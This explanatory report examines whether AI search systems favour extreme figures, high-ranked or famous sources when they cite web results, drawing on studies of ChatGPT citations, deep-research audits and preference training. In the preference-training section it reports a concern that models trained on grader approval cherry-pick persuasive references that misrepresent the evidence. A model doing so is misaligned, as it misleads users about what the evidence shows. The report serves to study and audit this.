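# Do language models favour striking numbers and prominent sources when they summarise search results?

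## How an AI search answer is built, and what favouring a striking number means

A conventional search engine returns a list of links, and the user reads the pages. AI search, which ChatGPT, Google, Perplexity and others now offer, adds a language model, which is software trained on a very large amount of text to write text of its own. The model receives some of the search results, writes a few paragraphs and links statements in them to web pages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the system retrieves documents before the model generates an answer from them. Google describes it as a way to make AI answers more accurate and up to date.

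A search may return dozens of pages, but the model cites only a handful and may repeat just one or two numbers from them. Someone who reads "up to 47 per cent" in the answer rarely sees the other estimates, so they usually can't tell whether 47 is typical or an outlier. The question is whether the figures and sources in the answer are typical of what the search returned, or whether the model included them because they are extreme, well placed, famous or often repeated.

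### From the question to the answer

When someone asks a question, the model first decides whether to search. If it does, it usually writes its own queries. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", look at the results, and then send a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". In its example, a question about a lawn full of weeds could become "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals".

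Those two lawn queries will bring back rather different pages, and the wording of a query also affects which numbers come back. The shop owner's question could reasonably be rewritten as "average late delivery rate" or "worst couriers for late parcels", and the second will turn up higher figures. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent during live answers and recovered many of the search queries. In the two settings they studied most closely, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT did not search for the user's exact words in any observed run. When the question was in Chinese, it searched only in English in 67 to 70 per cent of runs.

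The search engine then returns a ranked list drawn from the candidate pool, which is all the documents that were available for the question, whether or not the model read or cited them. Each entry is typically a title, an address and a snippet (a short extract). Opening the page is a separate step. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, documents searching and fetching as separate operations. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists separate actions for searching, opening a page and finding text within it, and only the company's reasoning models can open pages or find text in them. So "reading a source" can mean reading anything from a whole article to a couple of sentences. Among the GPT-5.5 Instant results that Jiang and colleagues examined, 16.9 per cent of the cited snippets ran to 500 characters or more, compared with 1.9 per cent of the uncited ones. Five hundred characters is about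 eighty words, which is enough for a headline figure but often not for the sample behind it or for what the researchers counted as "late".

Finally, the model writes the answer and cites some of the sources it retrieved. Choosing which ones to cite is called citation selection. The counts below show how sharply the sources are narrowed down. They come from Jiang and colleagues and from *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), which asked a small OpenAI model 651 questions about US home internet through the company's programming interface.

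| Model setting | Queries per answer | Pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant (Jiang and colleagues) | 2.36 | 39.4 | 5.91 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (Jiang and colleagues) | 1.06 | 18.7 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (Jiang and colleagues) | 11.82 | 73.5 | 7.81 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (Jiang and colleagues) | 1.45 | 23.5 | 6.53 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (Chen and Koudas) | about 4 | 26 | 3 |

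The two teams count differently. Jiang and colleagues include supporting pages attached to a chosen reference, even when the user doesn't see them listed separately, which raises their totals. Still, GPT-5.4 Thinking gathered about three times as many pages as GPT-5.5 Instant but cited roughly one more. The comparison is loose because GPT-5.4 Thinking answered a smaller set of questions. Longer searches seem mostly to add pages that the answer doesn't cite.

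### The chance of a citation as a product

Each of these steps can lose a source, so the chance that an answer cites a given page is a product of three chances:

P(cited) = P(retrieved) × P(read, if retrieved) × P(cited, if read)

The factors roughly match the stages of retrieval, content extraction and response generation that *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) distinguishes. The factors have to be probabilities because the process changes from run to run. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model the same question twice in a day, the two sets of search queries overlapped by 2.7 per cent and the two sets of cited pages by 15 per cent.

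A hypothetical example with two pages shows why the split matters. The search returns page A 90 per cent of the time and page B 10 per cent of the time. The model reads each page in 80 per cent of the cases where the search returns it. After reading a page, the model cites it 25 per cent of the time if it is A and 90 per cent of the time if it is B. A's chance of being cited is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.18, and B's is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072. Answers cite A two and a half times as often because the search returns it more often, even though the model is much more likely to cite B after reading it. Citation counts alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model favours A.

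The formula holds only if the model has read every page it cites and the search returned every page the model read. Mehri, Mehrbod and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO*, state this condition for a two-step version of the formula and call it the nesting axiom. The replay by Chen and Koudas satisfies the retrieval part of the condition, since all 22,315 cited addresses were among those the model's searches had returned. But when Mehri and colleagues scraped ChatGPT's consumer interface, only 5 of the 604 credited addresses appeared among the 1,481 in the visible search results. Both findings can be true, because the visible results may come from just one of several searches, but they mean that users of the app cannot tell from the screen what the model read. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, the company's models identify more supporting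 pages while the response is being generated, so a link may point to a page that did not shape the sentence beside it.

For numbers, the product must also include the chance that the model repeats a particular figure from a page it cites. A page might report that 12 per cent of orders arrive late over the year and 47 per cent in the week before Christmas, so a citation to that page could support either number.

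### What training adds

Two models can read the same pages and pick different figures, partly because their developers trained them differently. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which gives it a broad base of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The result is a "base model", which continues a text and does not reliably follow instructions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that base models reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately. If the web quotes certain institutions and certain kinds of number more than others, a model can learn to do the same during pretraining.

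Developers next train the model on examples of good responses to instructions. They then usually add preference training, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people make these judgements and the model learns to produce the kind of answer they prefer.

People cannot grade every answer a model writes during training, so a separate reward model scores the answers instead. It learns from thousands of comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards high scores. If the judges liked answers with a bold statistic in them, the reward model can learn to score bold statistics highly, whether or not they were typical. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,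 Lambert (2025) explains that methods of this family adjust the language model directly on the preference data.

### Four ways to stand out

In this report, salience means any feature that makes a source or figure stand out without making it better evidence. Four kinds matter for search answers: extremity, position, fame and repetition. Extremity is how far a figure lies from the others, such as 47 among numbers in the teens. Position is where a page appears in the list of results. Fame is how well known the page's publisher or institution is. Repetition is how many pages across the web give the same number, which may appear on thirty pages because twenty-nine of them copied it.

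All four features can go along with quality, which makes them hard to study. A search engine tries to put relevant pages first, and a national statistics office is famous partly because it counts carefully. Ten teams that independently arrive at 15 per cent are much better evidence than one team, while ten news sites rewriting one press release are about as good evidence as the press release alone. A preference for any of these features is bias only where the evidence is otherwise equal. The features also tend to occur together. A startling number from a famous institute gets copied widely and ends up at the top of the results, so an answer that repeats it could be responding to any one of the four.

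Research on summarisation also uses "salient" to mean important enough to keep. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this by having 13 models summarise documents at lengths from 200 words down to 10 and tracking which information remained. The models were consistent from run to run, but what they kept matched human experts' priorities only weakly. Adverse effects remained in summaries of clinical trials even though only 26 per cent of the trial abstracts covered them, which is some reason to doubt that models select topics by how often they come up. Each summary drew on a single document, so the experiment does not show what happens when many pages repeat the same claim.

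### A correct citation can still mislead

A false citation links to a page that does not support the sentence it is attached to. These have been common. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, cites a 2023 audit of four AI search engines, which found that citations fully supported only 51.5 per cent of sentences and that 74.5 per cent of citations supported the statement they accompanied. In principle, a reader can easily catch this error by opening the link and comparing. An unrepresentative citation passes that check, because the page contains the number and the answer copies it correctly, but the reader still gets the wrong idea of the evidence as a whole.

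Here is an invented case. Seven sources estimate the share of online orders that arrive late, at 9, 12, 14, 15, 18, 22 and 47 per cent. The median, the middle value, is 15. The mean is 19.6, higher than five of the seven estimates, because 47 drags it up; without 47 the mean would be 15 as well. To see how unusual 47 is, take each estimate's distance from the median: 6, 3, 1, 0, 3, 7 and 32. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 3. So 47 lies more than ten deviations out, and the next most distant estimate, 22, lies just over two. (The more familiar standard deviation is a poor ruler here, since the outlier stretches it. By that measure 47 is only a little over two deviations from the mean.)

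A representative figure is near the centre of the estimates in the pool, or is a range that covers most of them. An example is "about 15 per cent, with most estimates between 9 and 22". An answer that said "up to 47 per cent" would mislead readers even if its citation were correct.

The words "up to" tell the reader that 47 is a maximum, but they are a weak warning. Hastak and Murphy (2012), in *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an "Up To" Savings Claim*, tested a real advertisement that promised savings of "up to 47%" on heating and cooling bills. Of the 114 people who saw it in that form, 45.6 per cent reported the claim as a flat 47 per cent and 26.3 per cent kept the "up to". Another group saw the same advertisement with a box stating that the average owner saved about 25 per cent. That group's mean estimate of the average saving was 36.2 per cent, against 37.1 per cent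 without the box. The participants saw a print advertisement in shopping malls, and readers of an AI answer may be more or less careful. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency that commissioned the test, took it as support for its view that advertisers who write "up to" should be able to show that customers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances.

Human writers also favour striking numbers. People who rewrite web pages to make them more prominent in AI answers often promise gains of "up to 40%". Martinez traces the figure to the best result in the field's founding paper, where adding quotations raised a page's weighted share of the answer from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent. Making the prose more fluent raised it only to 24.7, and stuffing in keywords lowered it to 17.7. The researchers gave the model the page in every case, so the experiment did not test whether a search would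 find it. A language model that repeats "up to 40%" may just be copying people's earlier choice to quote the best result.

The late orders example also shows how a model can report a misleading number without favouring it. Suppose the model opened only the pages giving 18, 22 and 47 per cent. Their average is 29 per cent, which isn't close to the figure in any of the seven sources. Taking the middle value would be more cautious, but the result, 22, is still well above the median of the full pool. The model could report either figure without mishandling what it read. If it had opened all seven pages and written "up to 47 per cent", it would have selected the high number itself. The user sees an inflated number either way, but better retrieval would fix the problem only where the model had missed some of the pages.

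Sometimes the extreme figure is the right one to report. The 47 might come from couriers' tracking records for every parcel in the country, and the other six from small surveys of customers who half remember when a package was due. In that case 47 is the best estimate, and the median summarises weak evidence. The shop owner might also have asked how bad delays can get in December, to decide how early to ship, and an answer of 15 per cent would not help. Or the sources might define "late" differently, as an hour past the promised time in one and three days in another, so that averaging them makes little sense. In each of these cases a good answer gives the 47 and explains where it comes from. A model favours a striking number when it chooses 47 although nothing about the study or the question calls for it, and leaves out that the other six estimates lie between 9 and 22.

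## Four explanations of why some sources and figures win

Suppose the shop owner's answer reads "up to 47 per cent". The search may have returned the page with that figure and missed most of the others. The figure may come from an institution that the model learned to favour in pretraining. The people who graded answers during preference training may have liked bold numbers. Or the page may have answered the question most directly, whatever the size of the number. Researchers have made a serious case for each explanation, but they have mostly studied which source or which side of an argument wins, so applying their findings to figures takes an extra step.

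### Search ranking: a faithful summary of a skewed sample

On this view, the model summarises its sources accurately, but the search that found them was skewed. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* about deep research agents, models that run many searches in a row and write a long report with citations. An agent that finds a supporting study early may phrase its next query in similar terms, open more results that agree, and stop before it finds any counterevidence. Its report can then summarise everything it read accurately and still reach the wrong conclusion.

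Xiao and colleagues express this as the difference between the average score of all the candidate documents and the average score of those the agent opened. Scores run from −1 (strong evidence against a claim) to +1 (strong evidence for it). In an invented pool of ten equally strong studies, four for a claim and six against, the average is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2. An agent that opens three of the supporting studies and one opposing study gets (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and will faithfully report that the evidence favours the claim. Changing only the order of the results can create such a gap. When Xiao and colleagues listed either the supporting or the opposing medical studies first, the average score of the studies their agents opened moved by 0.24.

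This explanation doesn't require any bias in the model, and it fits what happens in commercial systems. Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website and found that how often a page appeared in ChatGPT's search results, and how high, explained 32 per cent of the variation in citations, while the features of the pages themselves explained 2.8 per cent. Pages with more incoming links also got more citations, especially from Google's Gemini, so if striking figures attract links, they may turn up more often in what a model reads.

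A model that receives 26 pages and cites 3 still has to choose among the pages the search returned. A high rank is also partly a sign of quality. Jiang and colleagues found that pages that kept appearing across repeated ChatGPT searches were more likely to be cited in a further run, but a page may keep appearing because it fits the question best.

### Pretraining: the model has learned who is prominent

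Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) propose the "latent source preference hypothesis" in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. According to this hypothesis, a model trained on the web learns the public standing of newspapers, journals and shops along with facts about them. That standing then affects which information the model passes on, so it favours a sentence attributed to one source over the same sentence attributed to another. Khan and colleagues tested twelve models from six developers and found that those with strong preferences ranked sources similarly, possibly because they had learned from many of the same web pages. The preferences can also be sensible. For example, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96 per cent of comparisons when its name was on medical papers and 19 per cent when it was on computer vision papers.

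Learning to predict text could teach a model to weigh sources, because a reliable source helps it predict other text. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, give the example of a Wikipedia article, which is more useful for prediction than a post on the message board 4chan. To test the idea, they gave famous people random aliases and trained a small model on statements about which alias belonged to whom, mixed with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags, one used only for statements that agreed with the answers and the other only for statements that did not. They then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without any questions. Its later answers showed that it had learned more from the statements with the reliable tag.

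The differences were small, and they concern what a model learns during training. Choosing among ten pages in a prompt is a different task, and the same tendency may not apply. But the pretraining explanation extends easily to numbers. If "47 per cent" appeared on thousands of pages in the training data, the model will assign it a high probability as a continuation, whichever page supplies it.

Frequency in the training data does not seem to be enough to explain which sources models prefer, though. Khan and colleagues counted how often the names of news outlets appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten large training collections. Fox News had high counts but ranked low with the models, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and ranked well. If pretraining is responsible, models must be learning something closer to reputation than to fame. Khan and colleagues leave the cause open.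 Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, concluded that pretraining was the main source of cognitive biases more generally.

### Preference training: graders reward what looks convincing

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the first AI search systems, for which OpenAI's researchers trained the language model GPT-3 to search the web, collect references and write answers from them. Human labellers then compared the answers. Because checking a technical claim from scratch is hard, the labellers judged how well the references supported it. The researchers warned that this gives a model an incentive to "cherry-pick references" that will persuade the labellers, whether or not those references represent the evidence fairly. They expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

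A slight preference among graders can have a large effect. The mid-sized version of WebGPT wrote 16 answers to each question and kept the one that its reward model scored highest. Suppose that one draft in ten contains a dramatic figure, and that the reward model scores all drafts equally except for a tiny bonus for such a figure. A draft with a dramatic figure would then win whenever there was at least one among the 16, so these figures would appear in 81 per cent of final answers (1 − 0.9¹⁶), compared with 10 per cent of drafts. Real drafts differ in many other ways, which would dilute the effect.

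People do seem to have such tastes when it comes to citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected over 12,000 votes from users who saw two anonymous AI search answers side by side. Users tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, irrelevant citations were associated with votes for an answer almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, and they don't show whether voters also like precise figures or a confident tone. Users tended to prefer answers that didn't cite Wikipedia, which counts against the idea that graders simply reward famous names.

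Preference training could still teach a model to favour particular sources by accident. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, showed that DPO does this when the better item in the training pairs comes from one source more often than another. The model learns to use the source as a shortcut for judging quality.

### Relevance: the best match to the question wins

The last and least sinister explanation is that a model selects text that answers the question, whatever the text's other features. If a blog post is titled "How many online orders arrive late?" and gives 47 per cent in its first line, while a statistical bulletin gives 15 per cent in a table on delivery performance, the model may choose the blog post because of its wording.

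The classic evidence comes from Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024). They had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer or whether older people need less sleep. For each question, they searched Google for pages on both sides, had two models label each page's position, and kept only pages where the labels agreed. From each page they took the passage of a few hundred words that best matched the question. For Meta's Llama 2, this produced 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

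The model under test read one passage that answered yes and one that answered no, with an instruction to use only those texts, and then gave its own answer. The win-rate of a passage is the share of these contests in which the model sided with it:

win-rate = contests in which the model gives the passage's answer ÷ all contests against passages with the opposite answer

The analysis paired each passage with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders so that order would not decide the result. A passage with six opponents, for instance, appeared in twelve comparisons, and if the model's answer agreed with it in nine, its win-rate was 75 per cent. Wan and colleagues also asked models to rate how convincing each passage was on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings had little to do with the win-rates, so they are a poor guide to which passages a model will repeat.

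Similarity in meaning between the passage and the question strongly predicted the win-rate in every model tested except GPT-4, the most capable of the five. Phrases shared with the question also predicted it, but less strongly. Readability and variety of vocabulary did not predict the win-rate.

Wan and colleagues then edited the passages to test whether relevance was the cause. Some edits changed the style in ways that make a text more credible to people: they added scientific references or more information, or made the tone more objective or the language more technical. Other edits tied the passage more closely to the question, for example by adding keywords or a sentence that made the passage's position obvious. The simplest of these added a line at the top that quoted the question and said the text was about it. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end. Compared with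 the control, the relevance edits raised win-rates substantially, while the style edits made little difference or lowered them.

The line at the top helped the page even though it contains no evidence about aspartame. This makes the relevance view less reassuring, because a page can gain by looking relevant without answering the question any better. Apparent relevance is therefore also a kind of salience. The effect of the added sentence is harder to interpret, because the sentence makes the passage's answer clearer as well as more relevant.

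Wan and colleagues also could not test whether models favour famous sites, because they did not supply web addresses or publication dates. Their yes-or-no answers could not show whether models favour large numbers either. *MillStone* (2025), which tests how open-minded models are, argues that the wording of the prompts may strongly bias the answers. That matters less for the edits, since Wan and colleagues used the same questions for the edited passages and the control.

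### What later work confirmed and changed

In his survey of the field, Martinez calls relevance the most reproducible factor, with position close behind. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) gave six newer models two versions of a product review that differed in one respect, and recorded which one the model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, the models almost never chose a review of the wrong product, as an unbiased model would be expected to do. A more telling result is that they favoured a version with key terms from the question over one without them, at odds of between 6 to 1 and 40 to 1, depending on the model.

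Vishwakarma and colleagues got a different result on style from Wan and colleagues. In at least four of the six models, confident text reliably beat text full of "might" and "possibly", and claims with supporting tests beat bare claims. Formatting hardly mattered. The newer models may be more sensitive to confidence and evidence, but the two studies also measured different outcomes. Vishwakarma and colleagues looked at the first citation in an answer about a product, while Wan and colleagues looked at which side a model took in a dispute. Vishwakarma and both co-authors work at Sprinklr, a software company whose teams have tried out the resulting advice, so they have some commercial interest in the subject.

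Source names also influence models that can see them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that most of 13 models preferred facts from governments and newspapers to conflicting facts from individuals, although repetition could reverse this preference. Yet *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for search agents, found that models often prioritised a page's content over its credibility. A model can learn to prefer official names and still judge a page's credibility poorly.

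### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations can be partly true, and they interact. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT's model already associated a brand with a question, it included that brand in its searches 67 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent otherwise. So pretraining helps determine which pages the search returns. Relevance may then determine which of those pages the model uses, and preference training may determine whether the answer opens with their most striking number.

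The table shows what a researcher would see in the late orders example if only one explanation were true. The model already has all seven pages, except where noted. The swap exchanges the 47 and the 15 and leaves the rest of each page unchanged.

None of the explanations predicts that order should matter among pages the model has read in full, but sometimes it does. In the two-page trials by Vishwakarma and colleagues, the first page nearly always won, and *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were less likely to abandon a belief when the evidence for it came first. The effect looks much smaller in longer, more realistic searches. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) found a 42-point gap in citations between first and fifth place, but changing only the order moved citations by 8 points in one test and not at all in another. The pretraining view could be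 extended to cover order effects if models learn from ranked lists that the best items usually come first.

| Test | Only search ranking | Only pretraining | Only preference training | Only relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the pages | No change if the model reads all of them; a change if it opens only the top few | No change | No change | No change |
| Hide the source names | No change | Famous sources lose their advantage, but a figure the model remembers keeps its own | Sources lose any advantage that graders gave them, but bold figures still win | No change, unless the question asks about a source |
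| Swap the 47 and the 15 | No change, because the seven figures are the same | The famous source wins with its new figure, unless the model remembers the 47 itself | The 47 wins from its new page | The best-matching page wins with its new figure |
| Compare the model before and after preference training | No change with the same pages | The preference is there from the start | The preference appears or grows | No firm prediction, since either stage could teach a model to match the question |

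## How much is decided before the model reads anything

The same search doesn't always return the same pages, so two people who ask the same question can get different figures even from a model that treats all pages alike.

Jiang and colleagues measured this variation in ChatGPT using 80 questions from the Search Arena conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. They asked GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant each question 20 times, for 1,600 runs per model. Runs returned an average of 18.7 or 23.5 main candidate pages, depending on the model, and cited about 6.

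### The same question, twenty times

Across 20 runs of the same question, GPT-5.5 Instant's searches returned 132 different pages on average. Of these, 44.5 per cent appeared in one run, and only 7.7 per cent in 14 or more. Two runs typically shared ten or eleven pages.

On average, the search returned each of the 132 pages in about 18 per cent of runs (23.5 ÷ 132), and the answer cited a returned page about 28 per cent of the time (6.5 ÷ 23.5). Each page was therefore cited in about 5 per cent of runs. The search removed more pages than the later steps did, even without counting pages that never came up in 20 runs. These figures are approximate because the citation counts include some supporting pages that the counts of main candidates leave out. For GPT-5.3 Instant, the search returned a page in 19 per cent of runs, and the answer cited a returned page 30 per cent of the time.

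A search that misses some pages is biased only if a page's chance of coming up depends on its figure, for example because the model searched for the "worst" couriers. Suppose instead that a search returned three of the seven late-order estimates at random. The estimate of 47 per cent would be among them in 43 per cent of runs. The average of the three could range from 12 per cent (for 9, 12 and 14) to 29 per cent (for 18, 22 and 47), so one shop owner might read a figure more than twice as high as another's. Over many runs, though, the errors would cancel out.

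To check for that, an auditor needs to know what the search could have returned, which is hard to reconstruct from outside. Jiang and colleagues tried, but five pages of Google results for each question contained only 6.4 per cent of the pages that GPT-5.5 Instant cited in at least one run. Adding every page that came up in 20 runs through OpenAI's programming interface raised the share to 26.2 per cent. Someone who googles a question to check ChatGPT's answer will therefore miss most of the pages ChatGPT cites.

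### What predicts a citation

Some returned pages were more likely to be cited than others. Jiang and colleagues used AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well various signals predict citations. AUC is the chance that a random page the answer cited has a higher value of the signal than a random page it didn't cite, with ties counting as half. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

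| Signal | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| How often the page came up in the other 19 runs | 0.619 | 0.651 |
| The same, for whole websites | 0.666 | 0.709 |
| Length of the snippet | 0.612 | 0.625 |
| Position in the results | 0.561 | 0.623 |
| How recent the page is | 0.482 | 0.535 |

The first two rows use only the other 19 runs, so a page's appearance in the run being tested doesn't count. Recurrence is the best predictor, but a weak one. With GPT-5.5, the cited page had come up more often than the uncited one in about 65 of 100 such pairs, where guessing would be right in 50.

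Position in the search results is an even weaker predictor of citation. GPT-5.3 cited 24.0 per cent of pages below fifteenth place, and GPT-5.5 cited 19.0 per cent. Those rates are lower than the overall rates of roughly 30 and 28 per cent, but not by much. A page in twentieth place still has a real chance of being cited if the search returns it.

These associations don't show what would happen if someone moved a page up the list or lengthened its snippet. A page may keep coming up, or rank high, because it fits the question well. Long snippets may help by giving the model enough text to work with, or they may just be typical of certain kinds of site or of pages near the top. To find the cause, a researcher has to change either the position or the snippet length while keeping the page the same, as the experiments on document order do.

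### How far a search can tilt the evidence

ChatGPT's traces contain the pages that came back, but not which way the evidence in them pointed. Xiao and colleagues built their audit of deep research agents around collections where they knew both. With Yᵢ as the score of document i, on the earlier scale from −1 to +1, the two averages that the audit compares are:

candidate-pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) ÷ N, over all N documents available

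opened mean = (sum of the scores of the documents opened) ÷ (number of documents opened)

A third quantity, ranking sensitivity, captures how much the order of the results matters:

ranking sensitivity = | estimate with supporting documents first − estimate with opposing documents first |

If the agent's software logs how likely it was to open each document, the opened mean can be corrected in much the same way as a pollster corrects a survey that reached too few young people. Documents that the agent was unlikely to open count for more when it does open them. The formula is:

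corrected estimate = m̄ + (1 ÷ K) × sum of (Yₜ − mₜ) ÷ (N × pₜ × sₜ)

The sum runs over the documents opened, and K is the largest number the agent may open. For the document opened at step t, pₜ is the logged chance of choosing it, and sₜ is the chance that the agent had not stopped before then. A separate model predicts every document's score before the search begins. Its prediction for the document opened at step t is mₜ, and m̄ is its average prediction for the whole pool. The estimate starts from these predictions and adjusts them by their errors on the documents the agent opened.

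The earlier pool had four supporting and six opposing studies, with an average of −0.2. The agent opened three supporting studies and one opposing study, which averaged +0.5. Suppose that at each step it had an 18.75 per cent chance of choosing any given supporting study and a 4.17 per cent chance of choosing any given opposing one. For simplicity, suppose also that all the predictions are zero and the agent always opens four studies. Each supporting study then gets a weight of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.1875) = 0.53, and each opposing study a weight of 1 ÷ (10 × 0.0417) = 2.4. The corrected estimate is (3 × 0.53 − 2.4) ÷ 4 = −0.2, which equals the average of the whole pool.

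That run was lucky, though, because its mix of studies matched the probabilities. If the agent had opened four supporting studies, the corrected estimate would have been +0.53. With two of each, it would have been −0.93. The correction is right on average over many runs but can be far off in any one of them. Xiao and colleagues therefore keep only part of it:

final estimate = m̄ + λ × (corrected estimate − m̄), limited to the range from −1 to +1

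Here λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the two bad runs above would give +0.27 and −0.47. The drawback is that the lucky run would give −0.1 instead of −0.2.

### What the correction achieved

The first test used MS2, a collection of medical systematic reviews. Two open models searched pools totalling 3,169 studies for evidence on 200 review questions and selected four studies per search. A study's score was the probability that it found a significant increase in an outcome minus the probability that it found a significant decrease, so the scores don't measure effect size.

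Xiao and colleagues then ran a publicly available agent called Open Deep Research on 36 debatable claims. They replaced its web search with a fixed set of documents. For each claim, they ran the agent three times with supporting documents first and three times with opposing documents first, making 216 searches in total. The main results use only the first two documents that the agent selected in each search. In the table, "error" is the average distance from the pool average.

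| Method | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: ranking sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: ranking sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Full correction | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Partial correction | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical reviews, the partial correction reduced the error by 9.2 per cent and ranking sensitivity by 39.4 per cent compared with the opened mean, while the full correction did slightly worse than no correction. For the public agent, the partial correction reduced the error by 60.1 per cent and ranking sensitivity by 87.2 per cent. The predictions alone, which use nothing the agent read, cut the error by 58 per cent, so most of the improvement in error did not come from the logged probabilities. The opened mean was also easy to beat,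 because an average of two documents that mostly score +1 or −1 will usually be −1, 0 or +1.

In a longer test on debatable claims, with up to ten documents per search, a cruder method worked best. It moved the opened mean three quarters of the way towards the average result for other questions. Its error was 0.243, compared with 0.310 for the partial correction and 0.411 for the opened mean itself.

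The audit is more convincing as evidence that a search can skew what an agent reads. In the public agent's paired searches, both versions began with the same query and differed only in the order of the documents. By the fourth search, the two versions had issued different queries in 64 per cent of the pairs and selected different sequences of documents in 75 per cent. The early difference in ranking had therefore affected what the agent searched for next. The size of this effect on the open web is unknown, because Xiao and colleagues set how strongly the order influenced the choice of documents.

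The correction also needs a full list of the candidate documents and the probability of opening each one, which outsiders rarely have. If the agent could never open some of the documents, the correction can give only a range for the pool average. Let ρ be the share of the pool that the agent could never open, and A the average score of the rest. The pool average then lies between (1 − ρ)A − ρ and (1 − ρ)A + ρ. In one simulation, where the agent could reach only 3.6 per cent of the documents, the range always contained the true value but covered 96 per cent of the scale.

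Even a perfect correction would recover only the pool average, which may not be the best summary. Twenty-nine copies of a press release would count as 29 documents in that average unless someone removed the duplicates first. In the late orders example, the correction would recover the mean of 19.6 per cent rather than the median of 15 per cent.

### Why a corrected estimate doesn't reveal the cause

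Suppose one search lists supporting studies first and the opened studies have a mean of +0.5, while another lists opposing studies first and the opened studies have a mean of −0.7. A good correction brings both estimates to −0.2. The order still changed the mean of the opened studies by 1.2, even though the correction removed that difference from the estimates.

Xiao and colleagues prove this in general. If a method's estimates match the pool average in expectation for every way of searching, then the expected difference between its estimates for any two ways of searching is zero, so it cannot also measure how much the two searches differed in what they opened. The shop owner could learn from a corrected figure that 47 per cent is too high for the pool, but not whether the query, the ranking or the agent's choice of pages made it too high.

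Finding the cause takes an experiment that changes one part of the search at a time. Xiao and colleagues varied whether an agent chose its documents or received random ones, and whether it decided when to stop or ran for a fixed ten rounds. They ran all four combinations three times for each of 200 medical questions and two models, for a total of 4,800 searches. The effect of letting the agent choose documents was fairly consistent across the repeats, with an intraclass correlation of 0.68 for both models (1 would mean perfect agreement). The effect of letting it decide when to stop was inconsistent, with a correlation of 0.10. As the proof implies, differences between corrected estimates poorly predicted the measured effect of the agent's choices, with rank correlations of only 0.27 and 0.24.

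### Two million citations

*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (Moore and Dunne, 2026) uses a much larger dataset of about two million citations, collected over six months from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. Moore and Dunne work at Discovered Labs, which sells services to companies that want AI systems to cite them. The firm's analysts wrote the questions for 19 business software companies.

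Moore and Dunne's analysis covers far fewer pages than the headline number. They examined about 10,000 pages, and their main model uses 4,015 pages that belong to the companies or their competitors. Every page they examined had at least two citations, so the study can help explain why some cited pages get more citations than others, but not why most pages get none.

The most useful feature of the analysis is that it compares pages from the same website. Across all sites, slow pages had more citations than fast ones, probably because large brands tend to have both slow pages and many citations. Within a site, the association shrank to almost nothing or reversed. Overlap between the words on a page and the words in the analysts' questions was still associated with citations. An increase of one standard deviation in overlap went with about 30 per cent more citations, which fits the relevance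 explanation. This association was more than twice as strong for the companies' own pages as for their competitors' pages (coefficients of 0.77 and 0.31), perhaps because the analysts wrote the questions with those companies in mind.

Moore and Dunne also report that "domain authority" matters about six times as much as the strongest feature of the page itself, excluding word overlap. But they calculate a site's authority from the average number of citations its pages received, then use it to predict the citation counts of those same pages. This is partly circular, especially for sites with few pages in the sample. A high score could reflect fame, better pages or a closer match to the questions, so the result does not prove that sites are cited because they are famous.

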